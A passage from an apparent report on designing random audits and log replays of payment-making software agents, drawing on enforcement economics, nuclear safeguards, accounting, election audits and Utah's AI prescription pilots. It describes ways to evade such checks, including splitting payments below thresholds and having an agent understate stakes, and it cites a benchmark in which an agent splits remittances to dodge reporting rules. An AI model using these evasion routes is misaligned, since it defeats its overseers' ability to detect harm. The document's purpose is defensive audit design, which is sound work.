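|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 50% | 50% | $5,000 |
| In proportion to harm, up to 100% | 4.5% | 45% | 100% | $545 |
| Equalising uncaught harm | 0% | 55% | 95% | $455 |

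With 2.5 checks, v falls to $45. The $100 action then gets a 55% rate, and the other two get more than 95%.

A penalty changes the formula slightly. Das and colleagues study people who may lie to get a larger benefit, such as applicants who understate their savings. Rewritten for an operator who returns the money and also loses its deposit, their audit rate is:

p = max(0, (G − u) / (G + L))

Here u is the profit that the auditor lacks the resources to remove. A theft worth less than u needs no check, because a larger one is more profitable. Setting u to zero gives the deterrence condition, and setting L to zero gives the formula for v.

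With ten replays a day, u for the purchasing agent is about $416. The auditor ignores the $100 payments and replays 5.3% of the $1,000 ones, 48% of the $10,000 ones and 91% of the $100,000 ones. An operator who steals once can expect to make about $416 from any of the three larger sizes. Das and colleagues assume that a violator with several equally good options picks the one that hurts the auditor most, so the auditor again has to replay at slightly more than the break-even rate for any theft it particularly wants to prevent.

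*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a workday, and that software flags more than 30,000 of those accesses. The paper's method randomises the order in which auditors check the types of alert, because if they always worked down a list ranked by possible damage, a violator could choose a type that they never reach. It also caps the effort on each type so that the first few can't use up the whole budget. On six weeks of the hospital's logs, this method clearly beat methods that ignored how violators would respond.

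### Errors that nobody chose

Checks for honest mistakes should follow a different rule, because mistakes aren't aimed at the least guarded payment. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares protecting a set of sites against chance and against an adversary. The best policy against chance is to concentrate on the sites where protection does the most good, while against an adversary it is to spread protection to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally.

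Take the same three actions, and suppose the agent gets the $100 one wrong 10% of the time, the $1,000 one 2% of the time and the $10,000 one 0.01% of the time. A check costs $2 and prevents any harm it finds:

| Possible harm | Chance of error | Harm averted per check | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | $10 | $5.00 |
| $1,000 | 2% | $20 | $10.00 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | $1 | $0.50 |

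An auditor with 1.5 checks should always check the $1,000 action and check the $100 action half the time. This averts $25 of expected harm, compared with about $12 under the schedule designed for an adversary. A check on the $10,000 action costs more than it saves. But an adversary who knew this schedule would choose the $10,000 action, which is never checked.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes an audit scheduler that combines both approaches. It has a fixed budget and several kinds of check, each with a cost and an estimated strength, s, which is the probability that it catches a violation. If the checks work independently, a set of them misses a violation with probability (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… The scheduler picks the checks that most reduce the logarithm of this probability per dollar. For example, three $2 checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%,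 while one $6 check might catch 80%. The scheduler also randomises which claims it checks so that the agent can't predict them.

Randomness helps only if every claim worth lying about has some chance of being checked. An auditor who faces both theft and error could set the sampling rates for theft first, at about 23 replays a day for the purchasing agent, and use the rest of the budget to check the work where the agent makes its costliest mistakes.

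### Splitting a large payment

Suppose the auditor replays every payment of $10,000 or more and 1% of the rest. An operator that sends $100,000 to Northgate in one payment will certainly lose its deposit. If it sends 11 payments of about $9,091 instead, the chance that none is replayed is 0.99^11, or about 90%. Agents may also split payments this way. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes an attack in which the agent splits a large remittance to stay below the reporting threshold in anti-money-laundering rules.

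A short test, derived here, shows which schedules prevent this. Let p(s) be the audit rate for a payment of size s, and suppose the auditor makes a separate random draw for each payment. Two payments of s₁ and s₂ both escape with probability (1 − p(s₁))(1 − p(s₂)). Splitting doesn't help if this is no more than the chance that one combined payment escapes:

(1 − p(s₁))(1 − p(s₂)) ≤ 1 − p(s₁ + s₂)

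Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If f(s) stands for −ln(1 − p(s)), the condition becomes:

f(s₁ + s₂) ≤ f(s₁) + f(s₂)

Mathematicians call a function with this property subadditive. If the property holds for every pair of amounts, it also holds for splits into three or more parts, because the operator can make those splits by repeatedly dividing one amount in two.

A uniform rate passes the test, since each extra payment gives the auditor another chance to catch the theft. So does the schedule for the capped deposit, where f(s) = ln(1 + s/L) grows ever more slowly as s rises. Under that schedule, a single $100,000 theft goes undetected 9% of the time, but if the same sum is split into 11 equal payments, all 11 go undetected less than 0.1% of the time.

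The schedule for ten replays a day checks no payment below $416, so an operator could steal $100,000 in 250 payments of $400 without a check. The formula protects against only one theft. The 2013 audit game likewise allows each violator a single target, and Blocki and colleagues leave attacks on several targets for later work.

Between passing and failing is a schedule for which splitting makes no difference. It needs f(s) to be exactly proportional to s, so f(s) = λs for some constant λ. Solving for the audit rate gives:

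p(s) = 1 − e^(−λs)

The chance of escape now depends only on the total stolen. If λ = 1/L, this schedule also deters an operator with a deposit of L from stealing any amount. A theft of s escapes detection with probability e^(−s/L). This is never more than the break-even chance of escape, L/(s + L), because e^x ≥ 1 + x.

This table compares the schedules, assuming that one failed replay leads to a full audit and the return of everything stolen that day. The two right-hand columns use the splitting-neutral formula, with λ set for full deterrence in the first and for ten replays a day in the second.

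| | Capped deposit | Ten replays, one theft | Neutral, full deterrence | Neutral, ten replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for $100 | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.35% |
| Rate for $1,000 | 9.1% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Rate for $10,000 | 50% | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| Rate for $100,000 | 91% | 91% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Average replays per day | 22.5 | 10 | 24.2 | 10 |
| Best expected profit from one theft | $0 | $416 | $0 | about $4,800 |
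| Best expected profit from many thefts | $0 | No fixed limit | $0 | about $4,800 |

An auditor limited to ten replays should therefore accept a larger profit from a single theft to limit the profit from many. Full deterrence on the neutral schedule costs $3 a day more than the capped-deposit schedule, but it also gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching thefts that total $30,000, however the operator divides them. The capped-deposit schedule would catch a single $30,000 theft only 75% of the time. The neutral schedule gives every dollar the same weight, much as monetary-unit sampling does in accounting.

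A client who prefers a threshold can apply it to totals instead of single payments. *APort Vault* (2026) tests a system of payment permissions in which one policy lets an agent pay only one approved recipient, with a $500 cap per payment and a daily cap. Adding up payments by recipient would expose the 11 transfers to Northgate. It would not expose 11 transfers to 11 shell companies unless the auditor knew that the same person owned them all, whereas the neutral schedule doesn't depend on knowing this.

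### Why equal penalties invite the worst violation

An operator who has decided to steal still has to choose how much. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra deterrence that keeps a violator from committing a worse offense.

With a uniform 5% audit rate and a fixed deposit, a dishonest operator has no reason to choose a smaller theft over a larger one. The operator's expected profit is $450 from a $1,000 theft, $9,000 from a $10,000 theft and $94,500 from a $100,000 theft. The client could give the operator a reason to steal less by taking less of the deposit for small thefts, but that would make small thefts more attractive. It could instead keep the penalty the same and audit large payments more often.

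Stigler argued that both the penalty and the chance of detection should rise with the seriousness of the offence. In their survey *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the example of kidnappers. If the police put more effort into catching those who kill their victims, kidnappers have a reason not to kill, even if the sentence is the same either way.

Penalties need to differ between acts when the enforcer can't choose a separate detection rate for each one. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, assume it can't, so all the differences have to come from prosecution and punishment. They conclude that the law should leave some very minor acts unpunished. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) considers both cases. When every act has the same chance of detection, a steeper scale of penalties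 steers people who will offend anyway towards less harmful acts. When the enforcer can set a separate detection rate for each act, equal penalties are best.

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) traces the idea of varying the detection rate to three papers from 1992. In the most specific of these, by Mookherjee and Png, an enforcer that can see a signal of how serious an act is before investigating can set the maximum penalty for every act and adjust its effort to the signal. The amount of a payment is such a signal.

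Under the ten-replay schedule for a single theft, the operator expects the same $416 from stealing $1,000 or $100,000, but the client loses more from the larger theft. Even if it recovers the money whenever it catches the theft, it loses an average of about $950 from the smaller theft and $9,500 from the larger. The auditor can cut the operator's expected profit from either of the two largest payment sizes to $300 by raising their sampling rates, which takes only about one extra replay every 19 days. If the auditor makes room for that replay by checking $1,000 payments slightly less often, the expected profit from stealing one rises to $422, and an operator who can steal only once will choose a $1,000 payment.

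Bond and Hagerty point out that an enforcer with a fixed staff can't keep its promised rates when cases pile up. If a client has enough reviewers for ten large payments a day and 40 arrive, it can review only a quarter of them. Each violation also takes up a reviewer's time, which makes the next one less likely to be caught, so the same staff and penalties may lead either to very little crime or to a crime wave. During a crime wave, lighter penalties for moderate offences can help, because some people will stop committing severe ones, which frees investigators. A client that can buy more replays at $2 each is much less exposed to this problem than one that relies on human review.

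The amount of a payment doesn't reveal everything that happens in its segment, either. While placing a $20 stationery order, the agent might also send the client's contracts to a competitor. The auditor would find this only by replaying a segment it had no special reason to choose. Polinsky and Shavell call this kind of detection general enforcement, as when a roadside police officer catches both litterers and speeding drivers. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) finds that penalties should then rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. In the standard formula, the fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, up to whatever the violator can pay. At a 5% rate, a harm of $500 leads to a fine of $10,000, which takes the whole deposit. More harmful violations would forfeit the same amount, so any further deterrence has to come from more checks.

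### Stakes that are hard to value

A log may record the amount of a payment, but it doesn't record the harm done by a leaked contract or a deleted database. Polinsky and Shavell note that the expected harm of an act can be hard to calculate beforehand but the actual harm fairly easy to measure afterwards, which favours basing the penalty on the actual harm. That helps set the penalty after an audit, but the auditor has to choose the sampling rate before the harm is known.

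Here too, overestimating the gain is safer than underestimating it. Planning for a $2,000 gain instead of $1,000 raises the audit rate from 9.1% to 16.7% but adds only 15 cents to the average audit cost of each such action.

For actions without a price, the agent's permissions can put an upper limit on the stakes. An agent that can read one supplier's file can leak less than one that can read the whole archive. For payments, an enforced daily cap does the same. With a $500 cap, the operator can gain at most $500 a day from diverted payments, and a 4.8% chance of auditing each payment is enough to deter that with the $10,000 deposit. Someone other than the operator has to enforce the cap, or the operator could raise it.

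The auditor should not rely on the agent to report how much is at stake, because a dishonest operator can have it understate the amount. Suppose the agent labels each action "low stakes" or "high stakes", and the auditor checks 1% of the low ones and 50% of the high ones. An operator who wants to steal $10,000 can have the agent label the payment as low and expect a profit of about $9,800. To deter this, the auditor would have to check half of the actions labelled low, the same share as those labelled high, so the labels would no longer reduce the amount of checking.

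*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to reward advisers for honest reports, explains that the audit draw must be independent of the report, because otherwise a dishonest adviser will lie only where audits are rare. Paying more for good reports doesn't always help, because if an adviser gains more by pleasing the evaluator than by telling the truth, larger rewards make pleasing the evaluator even more profitable.

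The auditor can still use the agent's label to raise the audit rate above what the payment amount or permissions would justify, but should never use it to lower the rate. An honest agent can then draw attention to an action that might otherwise seem routine, and a dishonest agent can't reduce its chance of being audited by calling a $100,000 payment unimportant.

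## Inspection schedules in use, and harms that need approval first

To set a sampling rate from the deterrence condition, an auditor has to estimate what the operator could gain, and that estimate is often a guess. Inspectors of nuclear material, company accounts and elections instead decide the smallest loss or error they are unwilling to miss and how likely they want to be to find one of that size, then calculate the sample size from those two choices.

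### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It measures the material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear bomb. For plutonium, the agency puts this at 8 kg.

Suppose a store has N containers of equal size, and a country would have to falsify D of them to remove one significant quantity. If inspectors check n containers, each falsified one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Let β be the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. Solving for n gives:

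n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

If each of 1,000 containers holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, D is 10. With β at 5%, the inspectors need to check 259 containers, one more than the exact hypergeometric formula requires. The sample grows quickly when each container holds more:

| Plutonium per container | Containers that make up 8 kg | Sample out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 kg | 100 | 30 |
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 259 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 777 |
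| 8 kg | 1 | 950 |

The same rule works for payments. If M is the total theft that the client refuses to overlook, a payment of size s is a fraction s/M of it, and the audit rate becomes:

p(s) = 1 − β^(s/M)

This is the schedule under which splitting a theft makes no difference, with λ = ln(1/β)/M. For M = $30,000 and β = 5%, λ is almost exactly 1/$10,000, the value that fully deters an operator with a $10,000 deposit. The purchasing agent's auditor would therefore make about 24 replays a day by either method, but this match depends on the choice of M. The IAEA can only report a country that cheats. It has no deposit to take, so its detection probability isn't tied to a penalty.

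A country could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. A quick test that only distinguishes full containers from empty ones would miss this, so the IAEA combines quick tests on many items with slow, precise measurements on a few. In this example, 30 precise measurements would be enough if they can detect a missing tenth. An auditor who relies on human reviewers could do the same by having them check many payments quickly to catch fake suppliers, and compare prices carefully on a few to catch small overcharges.

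The IAEA also sets deadlines for detection, based on how quickly a country could turn each material into part of a weapon. Its goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. For an agent, the corresponding deadline is when the harm becomes permanent. If a bank can recall a payment within 24 hours, a nightly audit may catch a bad payment in time, but a weekly one usually won't.

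### Dollars in company accounts

Financial auditors first set a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error they are willing to risk leaving in the accounts. In monetary-unit sampling, they pick dollars at random and examine the whole entry each dollar belongs to. A $1,000 entry is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a $100 one.

If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the interval between the selected dollars is the tolerable misstatement divided by 3, the same 3 that appears in the bound for a clean sample. The purchasing agent's payments add up to $370,000 a day. With a tolerable misstatement of $30,000, the auditor picks a random starting point in the first $10,000 and then selects every ten-thousandth dollar:

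| Payment | Chance of selection | Average number replayed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | 9 |
| $1,000 | 10% | 9 |
| $10,000 | 100% | 9 |
| $100,000 | 100% | 1 |

Ten of the 37 dollars the auditor selects fall in the largest payment, so the auditor replays only 28 payments, at a cost of $56. If one $1,000 payment turns out to be completely false, the upper bound on the day's false payments rises from $30,000 to about $47,000, and the auditor has to look further.

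Sampling at a fixed interval is easy, but the starting point then determines the whole sample. The starting point must therefore come from public randomness generated after the operator has registered the log commitment.

The auditor still needs the bank statement to find payments that the operator never logged. A $20 stationery order has a 0.2% chance of being selected, even if the agent also leaked the client's contracts while placing it. An auditor who worries about such acts should draw a separate sample in which every segment has the same chance of selection.

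### Ballots and the margin of victory

In an election, a few misread ballots matter only if they change the winner. A risk-limiting audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine's record of each one. It stops when there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, and otherwise continues until officials count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Colorado began running these audits statewide in 2017.

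Let m be the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. If the machine counts a loser's vote for the winner, that single error changes the lead by two votes. For the reported winner to have actually lost or tied, the machine must have misread at least a share m/2 of the ballots. The chance that n randomly chosen ballots would all match anyway is then at most (1 − m/2)^n. Setting this equal to α gives:

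n = ln α / ln(1 − m/2) ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m

With a 5% risk limit, a 10% lead requires checking 59 ballots, a 2% lead requires 299 and a 0.2% lead requires 2,995. The methods that officials use also allow for a few mismatches, so they draw slightly more. In a large election, turnout hardly affects the sample size. Ohio's flat 3% sample did not depend on the margin, so a contest with 2,000 ballots would have had a sample of 60, far too few to confirm a 2% lead.

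Some voting systems don't keep a record of each ballot that auditors can match to the paper. The audit then has to rely on how the votes in the sample split between the candidates, and confirming a 2% lead takes about 15,000 ballots on average. Replay has the advantage of a logged output to compare with each result.

An agent's client can use the margin in the same way when a decision depends on a total. Suppose the client pays a monthly bonus if fewer than 1% of 20,000 segments contain violations, and the operator reports 0.4%. If the bonus is undeserved, the operator must have left out at least 120 violations, and about 500 replays, costing $1,000, would have a 95% chance of finding one. If the operator reports 0.9%, leaving out only 20 would be enough to get an undeserved bonus, and the client would need about 2,800 replays, costing $5,600, for the same chance of finding one.

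States that make good use of risk-limiting audits finish them before the election result becomes final, while a full count can still correct it. An audit of agent logs, by contrast, often happens after the agent has sent the money or deleted the files.

### When a later check comes too late

At an audit rate of 5%, an agent that keeps repeating a harmful error will make it 20 times on average by the time the auditor finds it. Twenty wrong payments of $100 would be a minor loss that the client might recover. But if the error gave patients the wrong medicine, finding it would protect only later patients, not the 20 who had already received it.

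A later check can deter irreversible harm, but the deterrent may be far too small if the operator pays only when harm occurs. Suppose an agent deletes old records, and its operator can save $200 a day by not making a backup first. Each day without a backup carries a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying data worth $5 million, so the expected harm is $5,000 a day. An operator with only $10,000 to lose has an expected loss of $10 a day, less than the $200 it saves, so it skips the backup.

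The client can do better by taking the deposit for any missing backup, whether or not data was lost. The relevant gain is now $200, and an audit rate of 2% is enough to deter the operator from skipping the backup. A modest random sample can therefore protect something very valuable if the log shows whether the operator took the precaution and skipping it brings only a small gain.

The danger is that the client misjudges how much the operator could gain from causing harm. If there is a 1% chance that a competitor would pay the operator $1 million to destroy the data, deterring the operator from accepting would require a 99% audit rate. A client who kept the rate at 2% would face an expected loss of about $50,000 from that possibility alone. No audit rate can deter honest mistakes, either.

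### Shavell on liability and regulation

Shavell compared penalties after the event with rules imposed before it in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a firm chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm it causes. Under regulation, an authority requires certain precautions in advance. Approving every act beforehand is an especially demanding kind of regulation. Shavell bases the choice on four considerations:

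- **Knowledge.** A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and what it would cost to reduce them. This favours liability, unless understanding the risk takes expertise or data that the firm doesn't have.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm that can't pay for all the harm has too little reason to prevent it. This favours regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. This also favours regulation.
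- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when somebody is harmed and sues, whereas a regulator has to oversee firms that never harm anyone. This favours liability.

Shavell concludes that society should often use both liability and regulation. Liability gives firms a reason to take precautions that the regulator didn't think of, and regulation sets minimum precautions for firms that liability wouldn't motivate.

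A tamper-evident log strengthens the case for using liability to deal with harm from software agents, because it helps victims trace the harm to the operator. Easy replay of the agent's actions also makes the harm easier to prove. But neither helps a small operator pay for a large harm.

### When approval costs less

A simple comparison, derived here, shows when a client should approve actions in advance. Let A be the cost of approving one action, including the delay, and e the probability that the approver stops a harmful one. A later check costs c, happens with probability p and recognises a violation with probability d. Let q be the share of actions that are harmful, h the harm that each does, and w the share of that harm the client can still undo after finding it. The average cost per action is:

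- approval first: A + q(1 − e)h
- sampling afterwards: pc + q(1 − pdw)h

Approval is therefore cheaper when:

A − pc < qh(e − pdw)

If nobody can undo the harm, w is zero and the condition becomes h > (A − pc)/(qe). Suppose approval costs $5, the later check costs $2 at an audit rate of 5%, and the approver stops 90% of harmful actions. Approval then costs an extra $4.90 per action, and it pays for itself above these levels of harm:

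| Share of actions that are harmful | Harm above which approval is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $54,400 |

When the client can undo all the harm, checking actions afterwards is often better than requiring approval first. In that case, replaying every action afterwards for $2 would be better than a $5 approval that misses one harmful action in ten, provided the replay detects every violation.

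The formula treats q as fixed, which is reasonable for mistakes, but q depends on the audit rate when violations are deliberate. If a 9.1% rate deters a $1,000 theft, q falls to about zero and the client has no reason to approve such payments one by one. Deterring a $100,000 theft requires a 91% rate, so the client is paying for nearly all the replays anyway. It can run them before the money leaves, which mainly adds a delay.

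A delay can also make a later check useful again. If the bank holds large payments until the morning after the midnight draw, or the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, w rises from zero towards one. Holding a payment takes much less work than having a person study it. But some actions can't wait, and nobody can take back a contract once a competitor has read it.

### Prescriptions in Utah

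Utah is testing several ways to move from approving AI actions in advance to checking a sample of them. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs temporary agreements that relax particular state rules for companies testing AI in medicine. One company, Nolla Health, runs an app that issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The app's price starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

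ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, of 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week. The app doesn't treat severe acne or offer oral medicines, and it can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans, which limits the harm from any one mistake.

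Two other companies have agreements for renewing existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for Legion, which handles psychiatric medicines, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, gives those for Doctronic, which covers nearly 200 common medicines:

| Company | Approval before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Final stage |
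|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Daily, for 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | None listed | Random sample of about 10% |

Legion's system must agree with the physicians more than 98% of the time in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. It can't make the riskiest renewals, those of antipsychotics and controlled substances, and it must pass the case to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Under Legion's agreement, only the remaining, routine renewals are checked by sampling.

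These stages can show that serious errors aren't common, but they can't rule out rare ones. If a physician approved all of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions unchanged, the 95% upper bound on the share needing changes would still be 3%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from the first 100. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

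A good record is at least better evidence when the concern is honest mistakes than when an operator may be waiting for lighter checks before it steals, because honest mistakes aren't timed to avoid checks.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Suppose a physician would change 4% of prescriptions, and a review costs $10 (a made-up figure) and catches 90% of these cases. Requiring approval for every prescription, instead of reviewing a tenth of them afterwards, then costs $9 more per prescription. That is worthwhile if the average harm from a prescription the physician would have changed is above $250. A cream that irritates the skin probably does less harm than that, since the patient can stop using it. Renewing an antidepressant for someone who is becoming manic could do far more.

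Moving to the later stages isn't automatic. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic was still in its first phase in November, with a practitioner authorising every request. In April the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment.

The state also keeps liability in place, much as Shavell would recommend. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the system. The company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla therefore can't cut back the physicians' reviews on its own, so the reviews are something like a binding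 audit rate.

### Approvers who stop reading

A draft law that Utah's AI office posted in November 2026 would make approval the general rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards wouldn't count. A system without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's, which couldn't waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could be sued like a health care provider. If there are several controllers, a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, which would help when the company that built the system has little money.

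The draft also rules out approval by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output properly. Anyone approving the purchasing agent's payments would face the same problem. Spending 30 seconds on each of 1,000 payments a day would take more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent approving honest payments. The approver would be tempted to stop looking, much like an auditor whose replays always pass.

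The client can measure how carefully the approver works by adding fake dishonest payments to the queue, with a block that stops any money from leaving. If the approver stops only 18 of 30 fakes, e is about 60% instead of the assumed 90%. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the harm at which approval becomes worthwhile rises from $5,400 to about $8,200. The client could pay for more time per payment, or send fewer payments to the approver and leave the smaller ones to the random sample.

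## Evidence that random audits change behaviour

The deterrence condition assumes that an operator will cheat less when an audit becomes more likely. Researchers have tested this on taxpayers, village officials and mayors, using lotteries to decide whom to audit or warn. Without a lottery, auditors mostly pick people they already suspect, who would behave differently from everyone else even without an audit.

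An audit can change behaviour through the threat of being audited or through the experience of it. Spot checks rely mainly on the threat, because the auditor never opens most segments and an operator planning one large theft may never have been caught before.

### Letters to Danish taxpayers

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the effect of an earlier audit separately from the effect of a warning in one experiment. They took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed Danish income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it wrote to randomly chosen people from both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

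Both the warnings and the earlier audits led people to report more of the income that only they could report, on which evasion was substantial. A warning that an audit was certain had more effect than a warning of an even chance of one. Neither the warnings nor the audits changed how people reported income such as wages and bank interest, which employers and banks report directly to the tax authority. Evasion on that income was already close to zero, because a false figure would not match the authority's.

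The purchasing agent's bank statement is an outside record, like an employer's report, so spot checks are more useful for violations that no outside party records, such as a payment to a supplier the client never approved.

The Danish auditors could count only the evasion they found, so the results omit cash that left no trace. The threat of an audit was also unusually credible, because the tax authority already knew most of each person's income.

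### Village roads in Java

Theft can continue even when officials know they will be audited. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, and government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. After the villages received the money but before construction began, officials in 283 of them learned that auditors would definitely check their project. A lottery among subdistricts decided which villages were warned.

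Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team also built four short test roads to find out how much.

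In villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The size of the drop is uncertain. It was 8.5 percentage points for roads alone and 9.1 when Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, but one way of adjusting for differences between areas cut the estimate for roads to 4.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

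The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The auditors visited one village in each warned subdistrict during construction, and went to all the warned villages only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Missing spending was no lower in the villages visited during construction than in the other warned villages.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when the audit rate was 100%. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly in the paperwork. For example, 38% had not followed the rules for inviting bids, and 17% lacked some receipts. Such gaps are suspicious but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials mainly risked embarrassment, because the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken estimated that an audit would reduce missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election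 within two years. In the deterrence condition, p was 1, but the chance of proving a violation and the loss if caught were often too small to deter theft.

Some of the corruption also shifted to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. In the audited villages, relatives of village officials became eight percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. The purchasing agent's operator could respond to replays in a similar way, by steering orders to a friend's company that the client has already approved.

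### Raising the audit rate in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit agency chooses municipalities to audit with the machine used for a national lottery, and television stations broadcast the draw. The usual chance of an audit is about 5% a year. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with the agency to raise this chance temporarily to 25% for 120 randomly chosen municipalities. In May 2009 the agency announced the list and wrote to the mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 municipalities a year later.

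Zamboni and Litschig then compared the auditors' findings in those 30 with those in municipalities that had faced the usual risk of audit. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement was about 10 percentage points lower in the group with the higher audit risk, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 points lower. Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict who was allowed to bid. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change.

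The higher audit rate had no detectable effect on health services or on a cash transfer programme for poor families:

| Activity | Typical violation | Penalty and proof | Effect of higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Favouring a supplier | Fines or jail, with a documented purchasing process | Less corruption |
| Health services | Closing a clinic during opening hours | Loss of the job at most, and staff can dispute complaints | None found |
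| Cash transfers | Paying an ineligible family | Neighbours and administrators can easily spot it without an audit | None found, because compliance was already high |

Zamboni and Litschig use these differences to explain the results. They also cite a study in Ghana, where the threat of an audit made no difference to how clinics distributed mosquito nets because the clinics already followed the rules.

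Brazil's 20-percentage-point increase in audit risk had about as large an effect as Java's 96-point increase, though the two studies measured corruption differently. The harsher penalties for corrupt procurement may partly explain this. One audit rate may therefore not suit every kind of violation by software agents. An auditor can use replay to prove that an agent paid the wrong supplier. But if a reviewer has to judge whether the agent chose a good supplier, the operator can dispute the judgment, and a higher audit rate may achieve little.

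The Brazilian estimates rest on only 30 audited municipalities in the high-risk group. The audits covered only federal money, so officials might have stolen from other funds instead. They might also have waited until the risk fell again. However, the Brazilian experiment changed only the audit risk, while the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors also changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

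### What people do after an audit

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018), the main study of the same Brazilian lottery, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. Its sample was 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020), so the lottery had picked some places more than once.

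A 2017 version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* points out that mayors don't have perfect information, so an audit can change what they expect. The study's model attributes most of the reduction in corruption to a greater perceived threat of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal action. An operator that sees 50 of its segments replayed every day already knows a lot about the audit rate, so it would probably learn less from one more audit. A first failed replay might still matter if it showed that the client really does take the deposit.

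*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied a random audit programme that covered more than 53,000 British tax returns. Audited people reported more tax for five years after the audit, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. One likely reason is that a sudden drop in a steady income would look suspicious once the tax authority knew its true size.

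Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. Even so, more accurate reporting later brought in 60% to 65% of the revenue from the audits, or £150 to £186 for every £100 recovered directly. A client may therefore undervalue its audits if it counts only the stolen money they recover.

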